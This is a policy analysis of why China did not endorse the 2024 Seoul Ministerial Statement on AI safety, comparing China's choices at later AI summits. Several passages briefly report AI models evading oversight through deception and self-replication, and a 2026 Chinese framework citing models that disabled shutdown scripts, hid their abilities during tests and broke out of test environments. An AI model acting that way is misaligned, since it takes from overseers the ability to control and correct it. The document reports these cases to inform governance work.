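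Three months later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main function was to represent China abroad, including in talks with other institutes, and that it showed few signs of testing models itself. They think the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. This is the best evidence that being outside the group of institutes mattered in China. It is weaker evidence about Seoul, because they trace the project to the Bletchley summit and the first institutes in 2023, so its founders had reason to want such a body before the leaders' group agreed to its network.

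### How much the design explains

The summit's design fully explains China's absence from the Seoul Declaration. The hosts chose a group that did not include China, and that group agreed the text. A government could join the declaration without being on the call. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* that Australia took part "only in the outcome document". But Australia had an invitation, and there is no sign that the hosts offered the document to anyone without one.

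The Ministerial Statement is harder to explain by the summit's design. Of the 27 countries that endorsed it, 17 had no part in the Declaration, and nine of those 17 took part in the ministers' session with the same formal status as China. The nine included India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Rwanda and Switzerland. If exclusion from the leaders' session had been reason enough to withhold support, at least one of them might have done so, but all nine endorsed the statement.

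The ministers' text also depends less on the leaders' work than the argument implies. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens by basing its conclusions on the discussion at the ministers' own session, which China attended. In the Japanese version, *安全、革新的で包摂的なAIの発展のためのソウル閣僚声明* (2024), the next paragraph praises the results of Bletchley before it takes up the three priorities from the first day in Seoul. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and countries outside a closed group could also accept "safety, innovation and inclusivity" as themes.

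A defender of the argument can reply that China's position differed from India's or Rwanda's. Few governments expect a seat beside the Group of Seven, so they lose nothing by joining on the second day. China had more standing to lose, and the leaders' group included its main strategic rival. Kenya could endorse the ministers' text in May and enter the institutes' network by November, while China had no such prospect. This reply is plausible and probably preserves part of the argument, but it changes the cause from the order of meetings, which affected many governments equally, to Beijing's sensitivity about its rank. No known Chinese statement contains a complaint about the guest list. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024), the state-run China Daily's report on the leaders' session, opens with a neutral account of the Declaration's aims and a list of its backers.

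Other summits offer mixed evidence on whether better treatment leads a country to sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke for China, and China signed the final statement with around 60 other countries (RTHK, 2025). This fits the argument, but the Paris text was different, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it even though neither had been given a lesser role.

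The Seoul summit on military AI in September 2024 is some evidence against this explanation. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that China attended but did not endorse the result, although it had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the previous year's meeting in The Hague. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the second meeting moved from shared understanding towards action. The Ministerial Statement, with its plan for severe-risk thresholds, went beyond the Bletchley Declaration in a similar way, so China may have objected more to the content of the new text than to its place at the summit.

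### Whether China saw a draft

The hosts' handling of the draft Ministerial Statement would be the best test of the argument, but very little about it is public. According to The Asia Business Daily, the South Korean presidential adviser Park Sang-wook told reporters on 20 May that "wording consultations" were under way "among participating countries". He was talking about "the summit declaration", which most naturally means the leaders' text. He did not say which countries he meant, or whether talks on the ministers' text were handled the same way.

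The number of invitations suggests indirectly that Beijing had some chance to read the statement, though perhaps not much time. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote on the eve of the ministers' session that the hosts had invited about 30 countries, but the Japanese list of participants names only 19 governments, including China's. Nine countries that were not on that list endorsed the statement. They were probably invited but sent no one to the session, so somebody must have sent them the text. China was also invited and had confirmed that it would come, so the hosts would have had to exclude it on purpose to keep it from receiving the text, which is less likely.

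On 23 May, the day after the summit, the Labour frontbencher Chris Bryant asked in the House of Commons whether China had signed the ministerial statement. Saqib Bhatti, answering for the UK government, replied to several of Bryant's other questions but not to that one. Later in the debate, the Conservative member Mark Logan asked about keeping China "in the tent". Bhatti said it was "really important for China to be in the room". He did not say whether the hosts had asked China to endorse the statement.

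The hosts' correspondence could settle the matter. If they sent China the draft when they sent it to India and Saudi Arabia, and invited comments from all three, the exclusion argument would fail for the Ministerial Statement, and the explanation would have to be the text or Beijing's wider preferences. If Beijing received a finished text a day or two beforehand, that would support the argument only if other governments outside the leaders' group had received theirs earlier. If the hosts never asked China to sign, then China did not decline anything, and the summit's design would explain both missing signatures.

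## The case that Beijing objected to the text

Another explanation for China's missing signature is that Beijing objected to the wording of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. According to this argument, the statement placed more demands on governments than the Bletchley Declaration had, and China dislikes international commitments that give other governments a say over its technology, so it sent an official to the discussion but did not sign. The hosts' correspondence with Beijing is not public, so the argument starts from the statement's published text.

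Without an explanation from Beijing, the argument depends on what the texts contain and on how China has treated the same dangers since.

### What the ministers added to Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration was broad. Its endorsers, including China, agreed that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm, either through deliberate misuse or because people lost control of them. According to Concordia AI's published transcript, Brian Tse reminded the ministers in Seoul that the endorsers were particularly worried about large-scale disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The governments promised to identify shared risks, gather evidence and write their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances and law, but they did not promise to agree on how much risk was too much.

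The ministers in Seoul took up that question in the summit's ministerial text. They plan to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They also plan to define the capabilities that could create such risks, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. In a press release issued the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

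The statement also gives examples. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. These risks are narrower than the Bletchley Declaration's concerns about biotechnology and control, and a laboratory could design tests for them.

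Bletchley's endorsers had also wanted better tools for safety testing. The Seoul ministers affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes and gave them part of that job. The institutes are to share good practice and test data "as appropriate" and "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines". Governments recognise that they have an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks.

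The next table compares both texts with the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which leaders had agreed the day before.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration and annex | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared severe-risk thresholds | No | No | Yes, with proposals due before the French summit |
| Help with weapons | General concern about biotechnology | No | Chemical and biological weapons |
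| Models beyond human control | In general terms | No | Yes, with examples |
| AI safety institutes | No | Yes, with a planned network of "key partners" | Yes, with shared testing guidelines |
| External evaluation of models | Testing, but not specifically by outsiders | No | Yes |
| The G7's Hiroshima Process | No | Yes | No |
| "Democratic values" | No | Yes | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

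The statement clearly went further than Bletchley in substance, but much less so in obligation, because no government promised to accept the thresholds the work might produce.

### The passages most likely to trouble Beijing

Most of the political language a Chinese diplomat would have wanted to cut is in the Declaration. The leaders call for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values". They continue to support a code of conduct for AI developers from the Hiroshima Process, an initiative of the Group of Seven, to which China does not belong. They also acknowledge the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a wider group of countries that back the initiative.

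The Ministerial Statement contains none of this and does not name the Declaration, referring only to the priorities "discussed on day 1". A government could therefore endorse the ministers' text without endorsing the leaders'. The statement mentions human rights twice, but China had accepted similar language at Bletchley. The ministers come closest to mentioning political systems when they hope that inclusive AI will "foster our shared values and mutual trust", without specifying those values.

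The Declaration may even have suited Beijing better than the ministerial statement in its treatment of the United Nations. It refers to the UN's work on AI, including a General Assembly resolution adopted by consensus and the planned Global Digital Compact. The ministerial statement stresses "multilateral discussion" and cites a Security Council resolution on weapons, but gives the UN no role in governing AI. It would therefore have had little appeal for a government that wanted the UN to lead.

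Any objection to the Ministerial Statement must therefore have been mainly to its substance. China could have kept the promise to promote external evaluations, which looks at first like the most sensitive part, without letting foreign inspectors examine Chinese models. The promise concerns models "developed in our jurisdictions", and a Chinese laboratory testing another Chinese company's model would count as an external evaluation. The passage on governments' frameworks for managing risk covers "commercially or publicly available" models, which leaves out secret military systems.

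The passage on weapons should not have been difficult either. It concerns help for non-state actors and cites the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which China has joined, and Security Council Resolution 1540, which China voted for. The ministers mention the institutes three times and add "other relevant institutions" each time, so China could have put forward one of the bodies already testing models there. Notes to Tse's speech name three: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-backed think tank, and two state-backed laboratories, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI.

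The threshold plan gave Beijing more reason to hesitate. Once governments agree on the level of capability at which a model's risks become severe, each can ask whether another country's models have reached it and what safeguards they have. The institutes best placed to develop tests for that level belonged to countries that had agreed the previous evening to build a network without China. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the press release that Britain would "continue to play the leading role on the global stage" in these discussions. Beijing could easily have concluded that it was being asked to approve a standard that its rivals would write.

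Chinese developers also had a commercial stake in how governments defined a threshold. Several of them released model weights openly, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Because the ministers' definition depends on whether "appropriate mitigations" are in place, an openly released model could be harder to keep within the threshold. But the same concern applied to the United States and France, where Meta and Mistral AI released model weights, and both countries endorsed the statement.

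### Does China resist commitments of this kind?

Some American analysts doubt Beijing's interest in international AI safety commitments. One told Axios (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026) that Beijing had used AI safety talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent foreign ministry officials who lacked technical expertise. The first round of those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, eight days before the ministers met in Seoul. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes China's willingness to make and keep "robust international commitments on AI safety" as low (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*).

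Both judgments date from two years after Seoul and concern China's general attitude. McGuire's also doesn't fully fit the case, because the Ministerial Statement was not a robust commitment. A government that expected to ignore its promises would have given up almost nothing by signing it. According to the same newspaper article, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, so Beijing was willing to accept at least one specific limit on AI that year.

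Other governments that guard their sovereignty endorsed the statement, including India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. India has refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its ministers are used to rejecting international rules they consider unfair. They would probably have noticed a serious threat to national control in the text.

The comparison is limited because promises about frontier models developed at home demand little of a country with hardly any frontier developers, and in 2024 China had more of them than any country except the United States. The United Arab Emirates is a better comparison because two of its developers had joined the companies' pledge the day before, and it too endorsed the text. But the Emirates had close technology ties with Washington and no rivalry with it comparable to China's.

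In his speech, Tse asked for more than the ministers agreed to. He urged them to draw on the five red lines from the scientific dialogue in Beijing that March. He also wanted the international scientific report on AI safety, which then covered misuse of biology, to cover chemistry and other dangerous fields. He suggested that the responses to a model crossing a risk threshold might include further safety research, assurances and human oversight until developers had shown the model to be safe.

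The ministers' text does not include such responses. Although Tse did not speak for Beijing, his speech makes it harder to argue that thresholds were a foreign idea with no support among Chinese specialists. He also told the ministers that academic laboratories in China were already studying model autonomy and the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology.

The British press release contains the nearest thing to an official account of the delegation's conduct. In it, the UK government said that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to continued engagement "on this work". The government mentioned no disagreement, but a host would probably have written much the same after a polite refusal.

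### China's own rules on the same dangers

Less than four months after Seoul, a Chinese standards committee published a list of AI risks that overlaps closely with the ministers'. The committee, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This list of weapons is longer than the one in the Ministerial Statement, which leaves out nuclear weapons.

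The framework also describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese framework.

The framework even proposes that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require safeguards for them from design through maintenance. It gives no figure for the threshold and does not propose that developers stop work on reaching it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* points out that few of the framework's technical measures were aimed at frontier risks. For loss of control, the framework lists only one measure, emergency controls on AI used in government departments,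 critical infrastructure and other key sectors.

TC260 published a second version in September 2025 that went further on weapons, warning that extremist groups and terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through AI systems. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training data inevitably includes dual-use knowledge. To guard against loss of control, the drafters wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

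The second version also introduced a system for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The ministers' plan centred instead on what a model could do. Under the Chinese scheme, a system could move up a level if millions of people started using it, even with no change in its capabilities. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention a level at which a developer would have to stop.

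TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, now treats loss of control as a present concern as well as a future one. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working and hid their abilities when they detected a test, and of others that broke out of test environments into real outside systems. This closely matches the ministers' 2024 description of models evading oversight through deception and "safeguard circumvention". The framework also warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, perhaps beyond people's ability to predict or control it.

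The new framework keeps the three grading factors and matches countermeasures to the level of risk. One of its aims is research into "consensus norms" for catastrophic AI risks, and its principles include building an international consensus on governance and keeping AI under human control at all times. Biological risks have also remained on the official agenda. In the same month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged them alongside loss of control.

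Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), confirms that TC260 wrote the third version of the framework under the internet regulator's guidance, so the framework carries more authority than an academic paper. But none of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the latest one a benchmark that regulators may follow.

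The standards that followed have been slower to cover frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms. Later that year, TC260 issued guidelines for grading and responding to AI security incidents, but *AI Safety in China #23* found that these did not explicitly address frontier risks either. China Briefing describes a more recent draft standard for classifying AI applications, with risk categories that mirror those of the second framework. Outside TC260, Shanghai AI Lab has gone further by working with Concordia AI on rules that require tests for extreme-risk capabilities before a model's release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from GCSP, a Geneva security institute.

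Beijing has not ruled out external evaluation either. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties and describe a role for outside bodies in testing and auditing open models. But Beijing has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that the American developer Anthropic supports.

Together, the frameworks seriously weaken the claim that Beijing opposed thresholds as such. Within four months of Seoul, a Chinese state committee named the same dangers as the ministers and proposed a capability threshold of its own. Chinese views may have shifted over that summer, but the committee's document is long enough that work on it had probably begun by May.

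A narrower claim remains plausible, that Beijing wants to set its own thresholds. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second framework was written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. They note that the regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, however, told China Daily that the framework brought China further into line with international norms. The two readings are compatible, since a government can borrow ideas from abroad and still insist on deciding for itself when one of its models is too dangerous.

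Chinese institutions have also shown interest in international rules on frontier risk, as long as the UN is at the centre. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a committee of the World Internet Conference, an annual gathering in China, proposed such a framework in November 2025. If Beijing objected in Seoul, it was probably over who would set the thresholds. But the frameworks would look much the same if the delegation had liked the statement but lacked permission to endorse it, so they don't show that anyone objected.

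### What became of the threshold plan

The governments that endorsed the statement had less than nine months to develop proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025. We found no account of any that they put forward, and the summit's final statement contains no severe-risk thresholds. Companies later published their own thresholds under their separate pledge.

Researchers were still trying to work out a common approach in the summer of 2025. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by an Oxford research group in June, proposed steps towards a "gold standard" for sorting AI systems by the harm they might be expected to cause. Each tier would specify in advance which safeguards and responses applied. The ministers had hoped to have something close to this ready for Paris.

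In hindsight, China would have given up very little by endorsing the plan. But Chinese officials may still have objected to the text in May 2024, when they had to judge it by what it might lead to. They could not have known that the plan would lapse or that Britain, its main champion, would refuse to sign the next summit's statement.

Governments have since returned to the subject in other ways. A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. GCSP notes that the scheme centres on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that their rivalry leaves any discussion of safety open to doubts about intent, access and verification.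 Shared thresholds would raise the same doubts, because each side would need a way to know whether the other's models had crossed them.

In September 2026 a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, responded by urging pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning the use of AI to build better AI. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, made a similar appeal to governments during that month's UN General Assembly. Campaigners had launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the previous year's Assembly.

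## The case that Beijing preferred other forums, tested against its later signatures

Beijing's concern in Seoul may have been who would set the severe-risk thresholds, and it had already said it preferred to work through the United Nations. Seven months earlier, China had proposed that governments discuss an international body for AI at the UN, and in May 2024 its diplomats made the case for the UN to France and the United States. On this view, China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement because it did not want a group of invited governments to become the place where countries make AI rules.

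No Chinese official is known to have linked China's non-signature in Seoul to a preference for other forums. The argument relies on Beijing's general statements about AI governance, so the best test of it is what China did at other summits, several of which were also held outside the UN.

### The alternative China had proposed

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, which met in Beijing on 17 and 18 October 2023. China's UN ambassador forwarded it to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). A foreign ministry spokesperson said that the Initiative "draws up blueprints for relevant international discussions and rule-making", according to the state-run Global Times.

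The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ends by supporting talks at the UN on "an international institution to govern AI". Earlier passages suggest why the UN appealed to Beijing. China wants all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", and wants developing countries to have more say. It opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese diplomats often use for American sanctions and export controls.

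Every member state has a seat and a vote in the UN General Assembly, where China can usually find support among developing countries, whereas the hosts of the AI summits choose which governments to invite. If 27 invited governments agreed on what counts as a severe risk, their definition might become the accepted one before the UN had started work. China would have helped establish a rival forum by endorsing the plan.

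The Initiative is evidence that China preferred a different forum, but much weaker evidence that it objected to the ministers' plan. It calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for AI to remain under human control at all times, both of which would have suited the Seoul summit.

### What Chinese officials said between May and July 2024

On 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to Paris, France and China issued a joint statement on AI. Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the two countries wanted international cooperation "building on work done at the UN level". They also agreed to help developing countries strengthen their cyber capabilities. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) adds that China was willing to join the AI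 summit France would host in 2025 and take part in the preparations. Neither article mentions the Seoul summit, then two weeks away.

The French statement only partly supports the argument. China put the UN first, but it also agreed to attend the next full summit in the series that began at Bletchley and offered to help prepare it. It is therefore unlikely to have rejected the series on principle.

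China took the same position in its Geneva talks with the United States on 14 May. According to the Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China argued for "the role of the United Nations as the main channel" for governing AI. It also offered to work with other countries, "including the U.S.", towards a global framework and standards "with broad consensus". Of the official Chinese statements on where AI rules should come from, this is the closest in time to the Seoul summit. But a "main" channel need not be the only one, so the wording does not commit China to refusing texts written elsewhere.

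In early July the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. According to Concordia AI, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. That week Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reports that Li said China was ready to work with other countries so that AI would better serve development and human well-being.

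The conference produced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which puts safety, reliability, controllability and fairness alongside development. It also calls for preventing terrorists and hackers from misusing AI, as Concordia AI notes. At a roundtable there, six weeks after Seoul, ministers from more than 30 countries discussed "AI safety bottom lines". China thus gathered more governments to discuss similar dangers than the 19 that had attended the Seoul ministers' session.

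Beijing seems to have wanted forums where it was the host, as in Shanghai, or at least an equal, and the UN was the most respectable of these. Its later statements are consistent with this preference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a capacity-building plan at a UN summit in September 2024. In January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang praised the UN's record on nuclear and biological governance and argued that it should play a similarly central role in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

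China's preference for the UN was steady, so it cannot explain why China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign at Seoul. The Bletchley endorsement came two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, when that preference was newly official.

### Chips, export controls and the United States

Tension with Washington may help explain why China didn't sign. At talks in Geneva, the US raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and China complained of American "restrictions and pressure", the Associated Press reported (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described "very limited consensus" and no material outcome. A commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS (2024), dated 21 May, the day of the summit's leaders' session, treated the complaint about restrictions as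 a key point in China's account and warned that talks on AI could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship.

More friction followed that week when a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to let the government restrict exports of AI systems, mainly to China, according to Duffy and Fendorf. The bill would expand the powers of the Commerce Department, which already used export controls to limit China's access to certain chips. The department had also announced the international group of AI safety institutes on the first day of the Seoul summit. Chinese officials could therefore see the same department organising tests for dangerous capabilities and restricting the hardware that Chinese developers needed.

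If governments had agreed on thresholds at which a model's abilities posed severe risks, American officials might have cited them as a new reason to deny China the chips to train such models. There is no evidence that Chinese officials reasoned this way in May 2024, but the worry would have been reasonable.

However, the dispute over chips predated the summits. The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023, only two weeks before both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In March 2024 China also co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. According to Concordia AI, the resolution covered testing and evaluation, and the reporting of AI misuse by third parties.

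The March resolution is the best evidence on whether the forum or the sponsor mattered more to China. China backed this American text on AI safety at the UN two months before declining to endorse a text with American support in Seoul. This suggests that the forum mattered more. The evidence is not conclusive, because more than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution and China would have stood out by holding back.

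### An official without instructions

China may also have had a more mundane reason for not signing. Its delegate may have had no authority to agree to anything, or Beijing may have had too little time to clear the text or not thought the summit worth the trouble.

Seoul was planned as a lesser event. A week after Bletchley, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT called the coming meeting a "mini virtual summit" in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). For Paris in February 2025, by contrast, China chose Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, one of its top 24 officials, as Xi's "special representative". President Macron thanked Xi for the gesture, according to a Chinese government account.

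Several Chinese ministries also shared responsibility for AI diplomacy. The science ministry sent its vice minister to Bletchley. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official, co-chaired the Geneva talks, and the industry ministry later represented China at an Asia-Pacific meeting on AI. A text on severe-risk thresholds would have concerned all three ministries and the internet regulator, and getting their approval could have taken weeks.

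Other governments managed to sign, though, some apparently without sending anyone to Seoul. China's foreign ministry had just negotiated a ten-point statement on AI with France and prepared positions for Geneva, so it could handle such texts that month. But this work may also have left it little time for Seoul.

Lack of time also poorly explains China's continued absence. At the New Delhi summit of February 2026, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the declaration within three days of its adoption, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). If China had only been waiting for clearance in May 2024, it could have asked to join later. It is not known whether the Seoul hosts would have allowed this, or whether anyone asked.

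Low priority is a more plausible explanation than lack of time, because a government that cared little about the text would have had no reason to hurry or to return to it later. This explanation requires no hidden motive, but the only evidence for it is circumstantial.

### Five texts and China's choices

China's record at five summits from 2023 to 2026 provides a rough test of whether Beijing preferred other forums. The table lists each summit's main text, using the Ministerial Statement for May 2024. None of the five texts is legally binding.

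| Text and date | Who was there | What it asked of governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; a Chinese vice minister | Identify shared risks and write their own policies | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 19 governments; a Chinese official of unknown rank | Develop proposals for shared severe-risk thresholds | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
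| Military AI "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, 10 September 2024 | 96 countries, including China | Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and apply international law to military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | More than 100 countries; a Chinese vice premier | Widen access to AI, make it safe and open, and support UN talks | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| New Delhi Declaration, 21 February 2026 | More than 100 countries, including China | Follow voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation | Endorsed | Endorsed |

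The military summit most directly supports the argument that Beijing preferred other forums. In *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024), Woojoo Hong reports that China told the ministers' roundtable there that it had already launched its own governance initiative. China was thus promoting its own alternative at a meeting whose text it declined to endorse. Hong infers that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it considers Western-dominated, but also reports another explanation, that Beijing did not want limits on military AI while American chip restrictions were holding it back.

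GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 of the roughly 100 countries present that September adopted the blueprint. China did not, and neither did India or Israel, which had both endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement in May. Military AI is a separate subject with its own sensitivities, and according to a footnote in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris text, like those of "previous Summits", covers only civil uses.

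Beijing probably did not object to the blueprint's call for governments to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Xi accepted that principle two months later in his agreement with President Biden, also outside the UN. China may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or to accepting the principle in a forum it had not shaped.

In Paris, China signed a statement containing language that would have seemed awkward for it nine months earlier. The statement, as the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it, acknowledges the Group of Seven's Hiroshima Process, which also appears in the Seoul Declaration, and calls for AI that is "human rights based". Whatever kept China from endorsing the Seoul Ministerial Statement did not stop it from joining the other Paris signatories in commending the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential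 in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and taking note of the voluntary commitments made there.

The Paris text also offered Beijing more. It cites the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and reaffirms plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel. It also lists the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual event, among the next milestones. Britain refused to sign, and a government spokesperson said the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", RTHK reported.

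China also endorsed the New Delhi text, as did the United States, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). An Indian official release, quoted in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), also lists Britain and Russia.

The New Delhi declaration has seven themes, including wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted AI, and AI for science. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it and that it contained no concrete commitments. The CADE Project's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary, so China committed itself to very little by endorsing it.

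### Where each explanation fails

The next table compares what each explanation predicts with what China did. "Yes" means the explanation predicts that China would endorse the text.

| Explanation | Bletchley | Seoul, May 2024 | Military AI | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What China did** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| It refuses texts made outside the UN | No (wrong) | No | No | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |
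| It avoids texts the United States backs | No (wrong) | No | No | Yes | No (wrong) |
| It refuses when the hosts give it a lesser role | Yes | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| It accepts broad principles but not specific plans | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It refuses when its delegate lacks authority, time or interest | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

The claim that China refuses all texts from outside the UN fits the evidence worst, because China endorsed the texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. A weaker claim is that China endorses outside texts if they defer to the UN. That fits Paris, but the Bletchley Declaration mentions the UN only in connection with its Sustainable Development Goals.

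The argument is stronger if it takes timing into account. In November 2023 the UN had barely begun to deal with AI, so China gave up nothing by joining the British declaration. By May 2024 the General Assembly had passed its first resolution on AI, China was preparing another, and the Seoul plan for thresholds looked more like competition with the UN's work. The Paris text supported that work, so the two efforts were compatible again. This account is plausible and fits all three summits, but it was constructed after the outcomes were known. It also has to account for China's offer to help prepare the Paris summit, which it was already making on 6 May.

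The American explanation does not fit China's decisions at Bletchley and New Delhi. Its defenders could attribute the Bletchley decision to improving US-China relations, since Xi and Biden were about to meet in San Francisco in November 2023. But relations were not at a low point in May 2024 either, as the Geneva talks that came out of that meeting had taken place the week before the Seoul summit. If defenders can explain each decision by the state of relations at the time, hardly any Chinese decision could count against the explanation.

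The exclusion explanation fails only for the military summit, where China took part in the ministers' roundtable and still did not endorse the result. Its fit with Bletchley is doubtful, given China's awkward place on the second day.

China's supposed dislike of specific plans matches all five choices, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who sorts the texts into "broad" and "specific" already knows which ones China endorsed. The Seoul ministerial statement, which China did not sign, could reasonably be called broad, since the ministers promised only to develop proposals. Xi also accepted a specific agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons.

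India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, stayed out of the military blueprint, endorsed the Paris text and hosted the New Delhi summit. Its choices match China's except on the Ministerial Statement. An explanation for China's non-signature therefore has to apply to China but not to India in May 2024, and no longer apply to China by February 2025. Rivalry with the United States or China's much larger number of frontier developers could meet both conditions, but so could an official never having received instructions.

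### Why Paris cannot isolate the cause

Several things changed between Seoul and Paris, so comparing the two summits cannot show which change led China to sign. France was the host and had involved China in the preparations nine months ahead. The text emphasised development and access, with less on severe risks. China had a full invitation and sent a far more senior delegate. The United States and Britain did not sign, which gave Beijing a chance to look more cooperative than either of them.

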